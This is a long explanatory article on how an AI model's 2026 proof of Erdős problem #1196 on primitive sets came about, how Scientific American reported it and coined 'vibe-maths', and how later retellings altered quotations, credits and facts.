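# "Vibe maths": how the AI solution of Erdős problem #1196 was reported, retold and corrected

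## The problem, the people and the events of April 2026

Erdős problem #1196 is a question in number theory about sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed it in the 1960s with two younger colleagues, András Sárközy (Sárközi on their early papers) and Endre Szemerédi. They conjectured an answer but could not prove it, and neither could anyone else for more than half a century. In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave the problem to an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, and got back a proof. Press coverage then spread the name "vibe-maths" for this way of working, in which a person gives a mathematical problem to an AI model and relies on its reasoning without working through the mathematics themselves.

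### Primitive sets and their scores

Mathematicians call a set of whole numbers greater than 1 *primitive* when no number in the set divides another. For example, {2, 5, 9, 21} is primitive, but {2, 5, 10} is not, because 2 and 5 both divide 10. The prime numbers form a primitive set, since a prime has no divisors except itself and 1. *A proof of the Erdős primitive set conjecture* (Lichtman, 2022) gives as examples the numbers with exactly k prime factors, for any fixed k (with k = 2 these are 4, 6, 9, 10, 14 and so on), and the whole numbers above some x up to and including 2x, where doubling even the smallest member gives a number greater than 2x.

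Many primitive sets are infinite, so counting their members is a poor way to compare them. Erdős used a weighted count. Each member n contributes 1/(n log n), where log is the natural logarithm, and the total is the set's Erdős sum, which one can think of as its score. For {2, 3, 5} the calculation runs:

1/(2 × 0.693) + 1/(3 × 1.099) + 1/(5 × 1.609) ≈ 0.72 + 0.30 + 0.12, or about 1.15 before rounding the parts.

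Adding 7 to the set raises the score to about 1.22, and each further prime adds less than the one before. The set of all primes has a score of 1.6366.

The sum of 1/(n log n) over all whole numbers from 2 onwards grows without limit, though extremely slowly. Erdős proved in 1935 that the sums over all primitive sets stay below a single upper bound. He later asked whether the primes have the largest sum of any primitive set. Erdős and Zhen-Xiang Zhang lowered the proven bound to 1.84 in 1993, and Jared Duker Lichtman and Carl Pomerance lowered it to 1.781 in 2019. In 2022 Lichtman proved that the primes' sum, 1.6366, is the maximum.

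### What #1196 asks

Most of the primes' score comes from the small ones. The number 2 alone contributes 0.72, while the infinitely many primes above 1,000 add up to only about 0.145. The block of whole numbers from 1,001 to 2,000 scores even less, roughly 0.096. Problem #1196 asks how high a primitive set can score if it contains no small numbers.

The smallest number with exactly k prime factors is 2^k, so a larger k moves the whole set of such numbers upwards, yet the set's score approaches 1 as k grows. The conjecture is that no primitive set scores higher in the limit. Erdős, Sárközi and Szemerédi (1968) stated it in terms of a margin in *On divisibility properties of sequences of integers*. In their version, for any margin, however small, there is a threshold such that every primitive set lying wholly above that threshold scores less than 1 plus the margin. The shorter modern statement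 is that if all members of the set are at least x, the score is at most 1 + o(1), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as x grows.

The conjecture appears to date from 1968, although it is often dated to 1966. Erdős, Sárközi and Szemerédi's 1966 paper, *On divisibility properties of sequences of integers*, left open a different question, about chains of numbers in which each divides the next (now #1217 on the same list). They stated #1196 in a paper of the same title for a 1968 conference in Debrecen, published in 1970. They wanted it because they thought it would probably settle the question about chains. Lichtman also dates the conjecture to 1968, which makes it 58 years old when it was proved.

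Before April 2026 the best result was Lichtman's, from the same article that dealt with the primes. It showed that for very large x the score cannot exceed about 1.399. Mathematicians knew of sets with scores arbitrarily close to 1, but could not rule out sets with scores of 1.39.

Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) close the gap in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* by proving that the score is at most 1 + O(1/log x). This means there is a constant C, the same for every primitive set and every x from 2 upwards, such that the score never exceeds 1 + C/log x. Because log x grows without limit, any excess over 1 shrinks towards zero, as the conjecture states. The theorem also limits how large that excess can be for a given x, though this limit falls slowly. Going from x = 1,000 to x = 1,000,000 doubles log x, from 6.9 to 13.8, and so only halves C/log x. The proof follows random routes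 down from a number through its divisors, each of which can meet a primitive set at most once.

### Bloom's website and the people around it

Erdős scattered thousands of questions through his papers and letters, and offered cash prizes for solving some of them. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved. He put the list online expecting that perhaps nobody else would use it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. In August 2025 he added a comment section under each problem, and a community formed where customer-service workers and students argued over proofs with some of the best mathematicians alive.

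Problem #1196 had probably been on the website for two months at most when Price tried it. Scientific American's *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (2026) reported that the site had 1,179 problems on 12 February, and the numbering seems to follow the order in which Bloom adds them. If so, #1196 was also added too late to be included in a study that a Google DeepMind team published in January, in which the company's Gemini model worked through 700 problems that Bloom had marked as open. Specialists had known the conjecture for far longer, and Lichtman's 2022 article sets it out in full.

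Price met Kevin Barreto in the summer of 2025 on a Discord server about AI. Barreto was a mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, in the second year by April 2026. Towards the end of 2025, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, the two began giving randomly chosen Erdős problems to the free version of ChatGPT. An AI researcher then gave each of them a subscription to ChatGPT Pro, the plan that includes OpenAI's strongest public models. They noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they learned to word their requests to make problems look easier than they were.

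Early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted what seemed to be their first success, a proof for #333, and announced it as, to the best of their knowledge, the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself and no human had solved before. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. By 4 January 2026, they had a solution from GPT-5.2 Pro to #728, a problem about when certain numbers divide others. Nobody could find an earlier solution, and Barreto used Aristotle, a program from the start-up Harmonic, to confirm the logic.

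Price had meanwhile settled into a routine of asking the chatbot for a solution, pasting the answer into a fresh chat with a request to check it, and repeating until something workable came out. He says he does not know enough mathematics to verify the results, and he relied on Barreto to find people who could. Reports of his education differ a little. Castelvecchi (2026), in the *Nature* feature *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, writes that Price lives in southwest England, has no formal training in mathematics and has yet to attend university. Quanta Magazine's reporter writes that he studied some mathematics in college but left before finishing. Both may be right if "college" here means a British school for sixteen- to eighteen-year-olds.

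Lichtman, the specialist closest to the problem, works at Stanford University. He proved the result about the primes in his doctoral thesis, then tried and failed to prove #1196. Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, is arguably the best-known mathematician alive. He was already a regular on Bloom's website before AI solutions began to arrive in large numbers, and he has since become the person journalists most often ask to assess them.

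Some of those involved also had ties to OpenAI, whose model produced the proof. Barreto said at the time that he would soon join OpenAI's science team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. Boris Alexeev, listed first among the later paper's eight authors, gives OpenAI as his address.

### From the chat to the paper

GPT-5.4 Pro was a large language model from OpenAI, available to paying ChatGPT subscribers, that could reason about one question for an hour or more before answering. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI programs write proofs in enough detail for a computer to check every step.

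| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 13 April | Price gives #1196 to GPT-5.4 Pro, which returns a proof after about 80 minutes |
| Soon afterwards | Price sends the proof to Barreto, who alerts specialists |
| By 17 April | The proof and the chat are public on Bloom's website |
| About 24 April | Scientific American publishes its article |
| By the end of April | A version of the proof passes the computer check in Lean |
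| 4 May | Tao announces the eight-author paper |

The chat took place on Monday 13 April. Scientific American reports that Price entered the problem on "an idle Monday afternoon", and a comment on Bloom's website entry, *Erdős Problem #1196*, dates the proof to 13 April. Alexeev and colleagues link to the chat in a footnote. The first eight characters of the code in that link, read as a hexadecimal count of seconds since the start of 1970, give 16:40 Universal Time on 13 April. That is late afternoon in England, and presumably when Price shared the finished conversation. This reading of the code looks sound, because a second link in the comments decodes to 17 April, the day its poster reported making it.

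The second link also shows that the proof must have been public by 17 April, because its poster spent that day questioning an AI model about Price's chat. The Scientific American article gives no date for Price's message to Barreto, which could have come before or after the post on the website. According to the article, Barreto saw from the message that the result was unusual and took it to experts.

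Scientific American's article describes the post as "just over a week" old, which puts the article's publication in the week of 20 April. It was out by the 25th, when readers of the technology forum Hacker News began to discuss it in *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, a thread started by pr337h4m. Another chat link with the same kind of code suggests that date. In that chat, a reader had already put the problem to the next model, GPT-5.5 Pro.

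The Lean check was still under way when The Decoder covered the proof, but it was complete by the time heise online published *Creative solution*, a late-April article that drew on Scientific American's. Castelvecchi credits Barreto with carrying out the check, using software from the Californian start-up Math, Inc. In the paper, Alexeev and colleagues credit the company and name the software as Gauss. The two accounts are compatible. Castelvecchi adds that few results of this kind are suited to automatic translation into Lean, because so much of mathematics is still missing from the language.

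In a blog post of 4 May, *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, Tao (2026) announced that the paper had just gone online. He called it a work in progress, which the group had released early because of the public interest. Its authors, in alphabetical order, are Alexeev, Barreto, Yanyang Li, Lichtman, Price, Jibran Iqbal Shah, Quanyu Tang and Tao. Seven list a university or a company under their names, and Price lists an email address.

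## The Scientific American article and the phrase "vibe-maths"

The story reached the wider public through one short article in Scientific American, *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, published on about 24 April 2026. Its text names no author. The most likely author is Joseph Howlett, who wrote the magazine's February article on AI and Erdős problems, but that is only a guess based on the subject.

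### What the article reports

Scientific American's main news is that Price got the proof "in response to a single prompt" and that the AI apparently solved the problem by "a totally new method". The reporter also describes how the proof came about and adds that Price knew nothing of the problem's history and that Tao and Lichtman have since shortened the proof.

The first caution comes in the second of fifteen paragraphs, which reports that experts have called Erdős problems an imperfect benchmark of AI's mathematical ability, because the problems vary so much in difficulty and importance and because many AI solutions turned out to be less original than they looked. Price and Barreto knew this from their own Christmas announcement about #333. But the next paragraph calls the new solution "different", so a reader is likely to think the caution is about other results. Part of it applied to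 #1196 too, since Tao suggests in the fourth paragraph that the problem was perhaps easier than people had expected and that a wrong turn at the start had held them up.

After that the text is mostly explanation, and the other reservations come near the end. Lichtman's complaint about the quality of the raw output is in the thirteenth paragraph. Tao's "the jury is still out" is in the fourteenth, which many readers won't reach. Tao was talking about the long-term significance of the idea, not the correctness of the proof. Just before that he says "We have discovered a new way to think about large numbers and their anatomy", which is high praise from a careful mathematician. The article ends with Lichtman's hope that the method confirms a hunch he had in graduate school, that a cluster of such problems belongs together.

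The article quotes only Price, Tao and Lichtman, who all had a stake in the result and were among the paper's eight authors some ten days later. A specialist from outside the group would have given readers a second opinion, though few people can judge work on primitive sets at short notice, and most of the article's reservations come from Tao and Lichtman. The article also omits Barreto's upcoming move to OpenAI, which The Decoder did report, and how often Price and others had tried similar problems without success. It doesn't mention the check in Lean, which was probably still under way that week.

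### Two headlines

The article has had two headlines. Its web address and the early reposts use "Amateur armed with ChatGPT 'vibe-maths' a 60-year-old problem", while the page itself uses "An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI". Magazines often write one title for the page and another for search engines, so both may have been in use from the start.

It seems more likely that one headline replaced the other. pr337h4m posted the article to Hacker News on Saturday 25 April, and the thread's title starts with the same four words as the "vibe-maths" headline. The next morning a commenter quoted the other headline and called it the "current" one, which suggests that there had been an earlier one. The magazine's later note about corrections doesn't mention the headline, but publishers rarely log such changes.

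Both headlines make the amateur the subject. In the "vibe-maths" headline, he is armed with ChatGPT and "vibe-maths" the problem, which leaves open whether he solved it. The replacement uses the verb "solved" and moves the AI to the end, as something he asked. The same commenter thought this dishonest and suggested saying instead that an AI solved the problem after an amateur asked it to. The commenter compared it to a headline in which a professor solves a problem by asking a graduate student.

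The line under the headline instead credits the AI with proving the conjecture by "a method no human had thought of", and does not mention Price. This claim is also stronger than the one in the body of the article, which describes the AI's formula as already well known in related parts of mathematics and only its use on this kind of question as new. In the body, the reporter wavers over the credit, writing that Price "solved—or prompted ChatGPT to solve" the question. Bloom lists Price under "additional thanks" on the website where Price posted the proof.

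### The correction of 28 April

About four days after publication, the magazine added an editor's note. The editors had corrected the description of the Erdős sum and clarified Lichtman's full name, Jared Duker Lichtman. The note does not include the wording they removed.

Tech & Business' *Amateur uses ChatGPT to solve 60-year-old Erdős mathematics problem*, a summary that was online by 26 April, shares whole phrases with the Scientific American article, so where the two differ, the summary probably preserves the text as first published. It calls the Stanford mathematician "Jared Lichtman", without the middle name, which fits the second half of the editors' note. The summary is not fully reliable, since it attributes one of Lichtman's remarks to Tao. It also contains two incorrect statements about the Erdős sum that do not appear in the corrected article.

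One of them is that Erdős showed the biggest possible sum to be about 1.6, and conjectured that the set of all primes has this value too. Erdős proved only that some upper bound exists. The sum for the primes didn't need to be conjectured, because anyone with a computer can calculate that it is about 1.6. He conjectured that no other primitive set has a larger sum, which Lichtman dates to 1988 in a piece for Oxford Mathematics.

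The other statement is about #1196 itself. Erdős supposedly guessed that "the lowest this score could be was exactly one". The set {1,000} is a counterexample. It is primitive because it has only one member, and its score is 1/(1,000 × 6.908), or about 0.00014.

In the real conjecture, 1 is a ceiling. Raising the threshold x only excludes sets, so the upper limit of the scores can never rise. It equals the primes' score when x is 2, and the conjecture is that it falls to 1 as x grows.

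So 1 is the lowest value that the *highest* score can approach. Scientific American seems to have printed this statement without the word "highest". Random Chaos' *ChatGPT Pro cracks 60-year-old Erdős problem with novel approach*, which drew on the Hacker News thread, describes the problem as being about the "lower bound" of the sum, which points to the same original wording.

The corrected article rightly says that as the set's numbers approach infinity, "the maximum score would drop to exactly one". But it still mistakenly credits the guess to Erdős alone, whereas Alexeev and colleagues credit it to Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi.

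### Where the word came from

The article's own text suggests that it did not coin "vibe-maths." Outside the headline, the word appears once, in a parenthesis about the AI researcher who gave Price and Barreto their ChatGPT Pro subscriptions "to encourage their 'vibe mathing.'" That gift came more than three months before Price tried #1196. The inner quotation marks are the magazine's and suggest that the reporter was repeating someone's expression, but they don't show whose it was.

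"Vibe-maths" follows the pattern of "vibe coding". English speakers were already making compounds with "vibe". The essay *are we vibing too much?* dates the popularity of "vibe check" to 2019 and "vibe shift" to a newsletter post of 2021. In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used "vibe coding" for a way of making software in which a person tells a language model what they want and can "forget that the code even exists". Merriam-Webster listed the term as slang a month later, according to Wikipedia's *Vibe coding*.

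Mathematicians had borrowed the word "vibe" by the summer of 2025. That August, Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, wrote in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that she had been tempted to try "vibe proving", meaning chatting about mathematics with a language model as one would with a colleague. In her experience, the model's arguments tended to be correct on standard topics and subtly wrong at the edge of research. Every model she asked made the same false assumption about her field, the theory of infinite-dimensional categories. The magazine had therefore printed a similar phrase about eight months before it used "vibe-maths" in April.

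In September the same term came up on a forum for Lean users. In the thread *Vibe Proving*, West (2025) described having GPT-5 make small changes to a proof repeatedly until the checker reported no more errors. People in the thread first called this "vibe proofing". Eric Wieser objected that it sounded like making Lean resistant to AI output (as in waterproofing), and suggested "vibe proving" by analogy with "vibe coding". West had just made the same change.

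The earliest dated use of "vibe math" seems to be in Mindplex's *AI-generated fun with vibe coding, math and physics* (2025), from 22 October. Its writer, a physicist by training, was using the chatbot Grok 4 to explore fractional calculus as a hobby. The article introduces the term with "Let's call this vibe mathematics", as if nobody had used it before. A research paper proposed "vibe reasoning" in December, and a group in Brussels published one on "vibe-proving" in February 2026. On 27 March, four weeks before the article about Price, the American radio programme Science Friday ran a segment with Riehl and another mathematician, Daniel Litt, called *Move over, vibe-coding. Vibe-proving is here for math* (2026).

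In the headline, "vibe-maths" seems to be a verb. The magazine is American and writes "math" everywhere else in the article, so the final s is a verb ending, as in "solves". The headline writer may have coined the verb, as no dated example of the exact form "vibe mathing" from before the article has turned up. To a British reader, who calls the subject "maths", the word looks like a noun. By 28 April it was being used as a noun, and ChatAI's *A 23-Year-Old Amateur Used ChatGPT…* (2026) attributed it to Price, who does not use it in any of his quotations in Scientific American.

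### How well the word fits

People who use these words disagree about how much the human needs to understand. Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, analysed more than eight hours of video of programmers vibe coding, which they define as writing code mainly through interaction with a language model. Someone who then reads every line could still be vibe coding by their definition, but not by Karpathy's, in which ignoring the code is essential.

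The mathematical versions differ in the same way. Riehl is an expert who can spot the mistakes. The Brussels group worked through seven chat sessions and four versions of a proof of a 2024 conjecture by the mathematicians Ran and Teng. VUB's *ChatGPT can autonomously provide mathematical proofs*, the university's own account, credits the model with most of the proof's structure and human experts with checking it and closing the gaps. *Vibe Reasoning* (2025) allows for people without such knowledge. In its definition, the AI does the reasoning and the human works from "intuition rather than domain expertise", sensing when to check, change course or stop. The human sends messages that would suit any problem, such as "try small cases".

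Price is nearest to Karpathy's original sense, since he did not follow the mathematics. Rye Howard-Stone, a bioinformatician on the Lean forum, had disliked the word for this reason, writing to West that "vibes imply you have no clue" what the machine is producing. Howard-Stone preferred "nanny-proving", because the people in that thread were watching over the results. Price's work on #1196 was further from nannying than anything they described. If the proof did come from one message, Price hardly steered the model, and the process lacked the back-and-forth that most descriptions of vibe coding include. Trend Reader's *An Amateur Just Cracked a 60-Year-Old Erdős Problem With ChatGPT* (2026) nevertheless explained "vibe math" as a long exchange with the model.

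The comparison with programming fails when a layperson tries to check the result. Someone who cannot read code can still run the program and see whether it does what they wanted, but they cannot test a proof this way, and a wrong proof looks to them much like a right one. In the thread started by pr337h4m, one reader gave Price's prompt to a Pro model and got an answer in 20 minutes, but wished they knew enough mathematics to tell whether it had worked.

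Another reader suggested having the model rewrite the answer in Lean, which set off an argument. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement someone typed in, but not that this is the statement they meant. One side held that checking a statement is far easier than checking every step of a long proof, which is why people use Lean. The other side replied that a Lean file is useless to a person who cannot read it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a leading advocate of Lean, had made much the same distinction in a thread on the Lean forum, where he said he would trust a machine to verify a proof but not to verify that the statement of the theorem is correct.

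Problem #1196 illustrates the danger, because a small change to its statement makes it worthless. In the conjecture, *one* threshold has to work for every primitive set lying above it. Suppose someone wrote it in Lean so that each primitive set could have its own threshold, beyond which its remaining members score less than 1 plus the margin. That version follows immediately from what Erdős proved in 1935. Each set's total is finite, so removing enough of its smaller members makes the total of the rest as small as one likes. Lean would accept a proof of this version, but the proof would have no bearing on the conjecture.

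Noticing the difference takes some training, but much less than following the proof does. A mathematics student could do it, and a student, Barreto, carried out the Lean check. So the critics on Hacker News were right about a person working entirely alone, but Price was not alone. Specialists also worked through the proof, and by the end of April heise online reported that Bloom's website listed the problem as solved. "Vibe-maths" is a fair name for how Price obtained the proof but a poor one for how mathematicians came to accept it, since they used their ordinary methods and a computer check.

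The word has since taken on a wider sense that suits the episode better. Yang-Hui He's *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), written up from a September lecture, uses "vibe maths" for the gut feeling that a statement is true, which mathematicians often have long before they can prove it. On this view, humans have always done vibe maths, and AI models are catching up. To make "proof by vibe" reliable, the paper proposes letting the model suggest arguments and using other software, above all Lean, to check them.

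## How the story changed as other outlets retold it

Scientific American's reporter had interviewed Price, Tao and Lichtman. Many outlets that retold the story interviewed nobody and took their facts from that article, directly or through another site. Within about three days, some of those facts had been translated into Chinese and back into English. On 27 April Verma (2026), in *23-year-old with no mathematics training solves 60-year-old math problem*, condensed the story to fewer than sixty words for the news app Inshorts and named the Chinese technology site 36Kr as the source. A much longer version, King of Computer Media's *A 23-year-old amateur mathematician relied on ChatGPT* (2026), appeared in Taiwan the next day. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) followed on 29 May.

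A second wave of coverage began on 16 May with *Erdos Problem 1196* (2026), an episode of More or Less, a BBC radio programme about numbers in the news. The episode included new interviews. BBC News Mundo's *El matemático que llevaba 7 años trabajando en descifrar un enigma* (2026) presented the same material in Spanish in early September, and Linternaute's *Mathématiques : l'homme qui travaillait depuis 7 ans à déchiffrer une énigme* (2026) presented it in French at the end of that month.

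In the table, the original wording comes from Scientific American, except in the last four rows, where it comes from More or Less.

| Original wording | Changed wording | Outlet | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtman calls the raw output "quite poor" | Tao calls it "quite poor" | Tech & Business | by 26 April |
| Tao: "It's a nice achievement" | Tao: "This is a beautiful result" | Verma | 27 April |
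| "an idle Monday afternoon" | "a boring Monday afternoon" | King of Computer Media | 28 April |
| Tao: "a slight wrong turn at move one" | Tao: "the wrong direction in the first step" | King of Computer Media | 28 April |
| "a ChatGPT Pro subscription" | "A $20 per month subscription" | ChatAI | 28 April |
| Price: "I didn't know what the problem was" | Price: "I don't even know what this problem is" | heise online | late April |
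| AI "appeared to solve" the problem | AI "resolvió" (solved) it | BBC News Mundo | by 7 September |
| Price: "a clever prompt" | Price: "une question astucieuse" (a clever question) | Linternaute | 30 September |
| Lichtman "had been thinking about" it for seven years | "Sept années de recherche acharnée" (seven years of relentless research) | Linternaute | 30 September |
| "primitive sets" | "prime sets" | Physics World | 29 May |

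These examples were found by looking for altered wording, so they cannot show what share of the retellings contained mistakes. They also cannot show how many people read each one, because a line from a one-person blog and a line from a widely read magazine each take up one row.

### A word that nobody had defined

Scientific American never explained "vibe-maths" or "vibe mathing", so later writers supplied their own explanations. An article on 36Kr by CSDN, a Chinese community for programmers, changed the phrase to "vibe matching". A spelling checker or a hurried translator may have added the extra letter. CSDN explained the phrase as asking questions by intuition and trying repeatedly.

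On 28 April ChatAI attributed the same explanation to Price, writing that he "described his approach" as intuitive questioning with repeated trials. His quotations in Scientific American and on the BBC contain no such description. ChatAI lists three small sites (ByteIota, Abit.ee and Webiano) and the discussion on Bloom's website as its sources, but not 36Kr or Scientific American, although the article contains quotations that Scientific American's reporter collected. The explanation probably reached ChatAI through one of the three sites, and the attribution to its real author was lost along the way.

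"Repeated trials" fairly describes what Price and Barreto had been doing since late 2025, but it fits the afternoon of 13 April much less well. *Как ChatGPT решил задачу, над которой математики бились 60 лет* (2026), a Russian article published by Hi-News.ru on 1 May, uses "vibe maths" more carefully. It applies the term to the pair's earlier experiments, which it describes as intuitive mathematics by trial and error. The article spells the term "vibe-мат", although *мат* by itself means checkmate or obscene language in Russian.

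Other writers took the word to mean something else. King of Computer Media described a "subversive" method in which the AI thinks freely and humans then choose among its ideas. Price could hardly have done the choosing, since he couldn't follow the mathematics. The aggregator Feedbagel, in *Amateur uses ChatGPT to solve 60-year-old unsolved math problem*, attributed the word to Price and explained it as using AI to explore approaches "no human had thought of". That phrase comes from the line under Scientific American's headline, where it describes the proof, not Price's way of working. Feedbagel also credits the piece to pr337h4m, who had only posted the link to Hacker News.

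### Where "a beautiful result" came from

Tao's supposed remark that this was "a beautiful result" is almost certainly a translation of a translation. Verma printed only that remark, but ChatAI has a fuller version that can be compared with the original in Scientific American. In the original, Tao speaks of a new way to think about large numbers "and their anatomy", calls it a nice achievement, and says the jury is still out on its long-term significance. In ChatAI's version, he speaks of large numbers "and their structures", calls it a beautiful result, and says its long-term significance "remains to be seen".

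The three thoughts come in the same order, but each distinctive phrase has been replaced by a near-synonym and the idiom about the jury is gone. Text usually changes this way when it is translated into another language and back. Verma links to 36Kr, which is probably where the English was translated into Chinese. No separate interview in which Tao says "beautiful" has turned up.

"Nice achievement" is mild praise, while mathematicians reserve "beautiful" for work they greatly admire. ChatAI did keep Tao's reservation about the long term, but Verma cut it, so Inshorts readers saw stronger praise than Tao had given and no sign of doubt.

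Some of King of Computer Media's additions are harder to trace. Its writer says Tao emphasised that the case does not mean AI will replace mathematicians. The Scientific American article, the only report the writer cites, contains no such statement, though Tao may well hold that view. King of Computer Media's article also puts a phrase about AI "expanding the boundaries of human thinking" in quotation marks and attributes the idea to Tao and unnamed others.

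The English text is a version of a Chinese one, and the names in it reflect this. Erdős appears under his own name and also as "Addiscus", "Edich" and "Adish". The headline calls Tao "Tao Zhexuan", the Mandarin form of his name, so many English readers wouldn't realise it refers to him.

A translation can also preserve the meaning while changing nearly every word. In Hayadan's *Artificial intelligence helps solve mathematical problems that have remained open for decades*, an Israeli article apparently machine-translated into English, Tao says that everyone took "a little bit of a wrong turn" at the very first step. These aren't his exact words, but they keep the sense of "slight", which King of Computer Media lost. The same article gets Erdős's name wrong twice, calling his problems "Erdosh problems" in one place and "Erdoğan problems" in another.

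### How Tao gained other people's words and work

Tech & Business attributed Lichtman's criticism of the raw output to Tao, as the table shows. Its readers therefore couldn't tell that the criticism came from the specialist who knew the problem best. According to a note at the end, the site's "editorial agent team", presumably software, reviewed the story.

BestHub's *How a 23‑Year‑Old Outsider Cracked a 60‑Year‑Old Math Conjecture Using ChatGPT* also credited a compliment to the wrong person. Erdős liked to speak of an imaginary Book in which God keeps the most elegant proof of every theorem. Physics World quotes an X post in which Lichtman called GPT-5.4's argument "a Book Proof of the result". In BestHub's article, Tao praises it as the first AI-generated work to reach that level. ChatAI has nearly the same sentence but credits it to Lichtman, so the two sites may share a source, and the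 attribution may have changed between that source and BestHub.

Credit for work also shifted to Tao, as credit for quotations had. Hayadan reported that Tao and other experts cleaned, refined and "formally" tested the solution. Tao did help to shorten the proof, but Barreto did the formal check. The mistake is easy to make because Tao is famous. He has a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and a writer who remembers that "a leading mathematician" said or did something will tend to think of him.

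Verma's summary makes the opposite mistake by leaving the specialists out of the checking. Verma writes that Price sent the answer to a Cambridge undergraduate and "they verified the result together". In the original, Barreto sees that the result is special and alerts experts. Readers of Verma's version therefore have a much weaker reason to believe the proof.

### Filling in the amateur's biography

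Scientific American wrote that Price had "no advanced mathematics training". Inshorts dropped "advanced" from its headline but kept it in the text. Landymore's April article for the technology site Futurism, *Mathematicians Claim Significant Discovery Using ChatGPT*, changed "training" to "degree". A blog post of 6 May, *23-Year-Old Non-Math Major Solves 60-Year-Old Math Mystery with ChatGPT?* (2026), called Price a "non-math major", which in American usage means a student taking a degree in another subject, but Nature reports that Price has not yet attended university. The blog post also says ChatGPT created "a perfect proof", roughly the opposite of Lichtman's verdict on the raw output.

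The first article doesn't say which country Price is from. Physics World wrongly called him "an amateur mathematician from the US", perhaps because the story had come from an American magazine. More or Less had introduced him as a 23-year-old Brit thirteen days earlier, and Nature places him at home in southwest England. Physics World also states that Price gave the model the problem "without other information". But his message, as a reader quoted it in the Hacker News thread that pr337h4m started, told the model not to search the internet and asked for a creative proof.

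The retellings also differ on the price of the subscription. On a Motley Fool forum, intercst, in *Amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem that stumped experts*, pasted the opening of the Scientific American article with "$200/month" in front of "ChatGPT Pro". Neither the magazine's current text nor Tech & Business' early summary includes that figure, which suggests that intercst added it. Hayadan gives the same amount. ChatAI gives $20, which is the price of a cheaper plan and a tenth of the correct figure. Its closing argument is based on how little money it took to get a result that professionals could not, although Price's subscription was a gift.

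Retellers also changed the account of what Price knew. In Scientific American, he says that he "didn't know what the problem was" when he entered it, meaning that he was unaware of its history. heise online changed this to the present tense and added "even", so he seems not to know what the problem is after solving it. The reporter reinforces this by writing that Price wasn't aware which problem he had solved. heise translated its German article into English, so the quote could have changed on its way into German or back into English. Hi-News.ru's Russian version kept the past tense, with Price having had no idea what the problem was.

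One mistake came from Scientific American itself. The Taiwanese outlet King of Computer Media wrote that Erdős guessed the "lowest value" of the sum would be exactly 1, as the magazine seems to have printed at first. The mistake is still on the outlet's page, which is marked as updated on 5 August, more than three months after the magazine's correction.

### Was Price bored?

Price's motive also changed slightly in the retelling. The original phrase, "idle Monday afternoon", was the reporter's rather than Price's, and described only the afternoon. King of Computer Media changed it to a "boring" afternoon and so came closest of these accounts to saying that Price was bored. If the site's Chinese text uses the everyday word *wuliao*, which can mean either "boring" or "bored", its readers may have understood it that way.

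No known article in English or Spanish calls Price himself bored, though one in Chinese, Japanese or another language may. The only basis found so far for the claim is one adjective on a Taiwanese technology site.

Other writers gave Price different motives. Random Chaos wrote that he acted "on a whim". Bhattacharya's Spectator article, *AI is revolutionising mathematics*, described him as armed "chiefly with curiosity" and summed up the story as "the outsider beating the insiders". Hi-News.ru's writer left out his mood and said the chat took place on "one of the Mondays". The Slop, which describes itself as an AI-driven newsroom, kept the original phrase.

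Price had been trying Erdős problems as a hobby for months. He told Scientific American that he was "just doing Erdős problems as I do sometimes", and told More or Less that he would sit at his computer trying them without really expecting anything to come of it. The phrase "on a whim" is misleading because it makes the latest of many attempts sound like a lucky first try.

### Retellings that improved on the original

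Some retellings were more accurate than the article they drew on. heise online's reporter had also read the discussion on Bloom's website, and credited the conjecture to all three of its authors, not to Erdős alone. The heise article gives the size of the gap that remained before April (about 40 per cent), the new bound, and the news that the proof had passed its check in Lean. It repeats Tao's warning from the forum that people run thousands of instances of these models on the problems and report only the successes. None of this was in the original article. However, the heise article contains the garbled quotation from Price.

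Landymore relied solely on Scientific American's quotations but attributed them correctly. The article includes Lichtman's criticism of the raw output and ends with a cautionary example from the previous October, when OpenAI's Kevin Weil promoted a supposed solution to another Erdős problem, then deleted the post because the model had drawn on an existing solution. The only error is in the headline, which says "mathematicians" made the discovery "using ChatGPT", when an amateur made it and the mathematicians assessed the proof.

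Physics World interviewed Bloom and François Charton, an engineer at the AI company Axiom Math. Neither took part in Price's chat, and the article is much stronger on the subjects they know. Bloom said that AI seems far better at some types of mathematics than others. As of May, he knew of nothing interesting it had done in category theory, a very abstract field that connects distant areas of mathematics. He also compared mathematics with particle physics, where machines collect the data and nobody records each measurement by hand. Proving theorems has always taken a person's time, he said, and this may have been a bottleneck.

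The article also describes a dispute about computer-checked proofs. David Bessis, a former mathematician who now writes about science, argues that a proof only Lean can follow may teach people nothing. Charton thinks software could translate such proofs back into language mathematicians can work with. The writer seems, by contrast, to have assumed that details such as "from the US" and "prime sets" were safe enough not to check.

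Software and people both introduced errors. The Slop and Tech & Business both apparently relied on software for their checks, but The Slop kept the role of the human experts, while Tech & Business swapped two of them. Physics World's coverage was written by people and also contained errors. Accuracy seems to have depended more on whether anyone compared the finished text with a first-hand source.

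Hayadan's coverage changed a lot in a few months. Its article from about May opens by calling Price "a nobody". In October the site published *בינה מלאכותית ובעיות המתמטיקה של ארדוש* ("Artificial intelligence and Erdős's mathematical problems"), in which Blizovsky (2026) asks what AI had really proved that year, who had checked the proofs and what Lean had confirmed.

### The mathematician with seven years' work behind him

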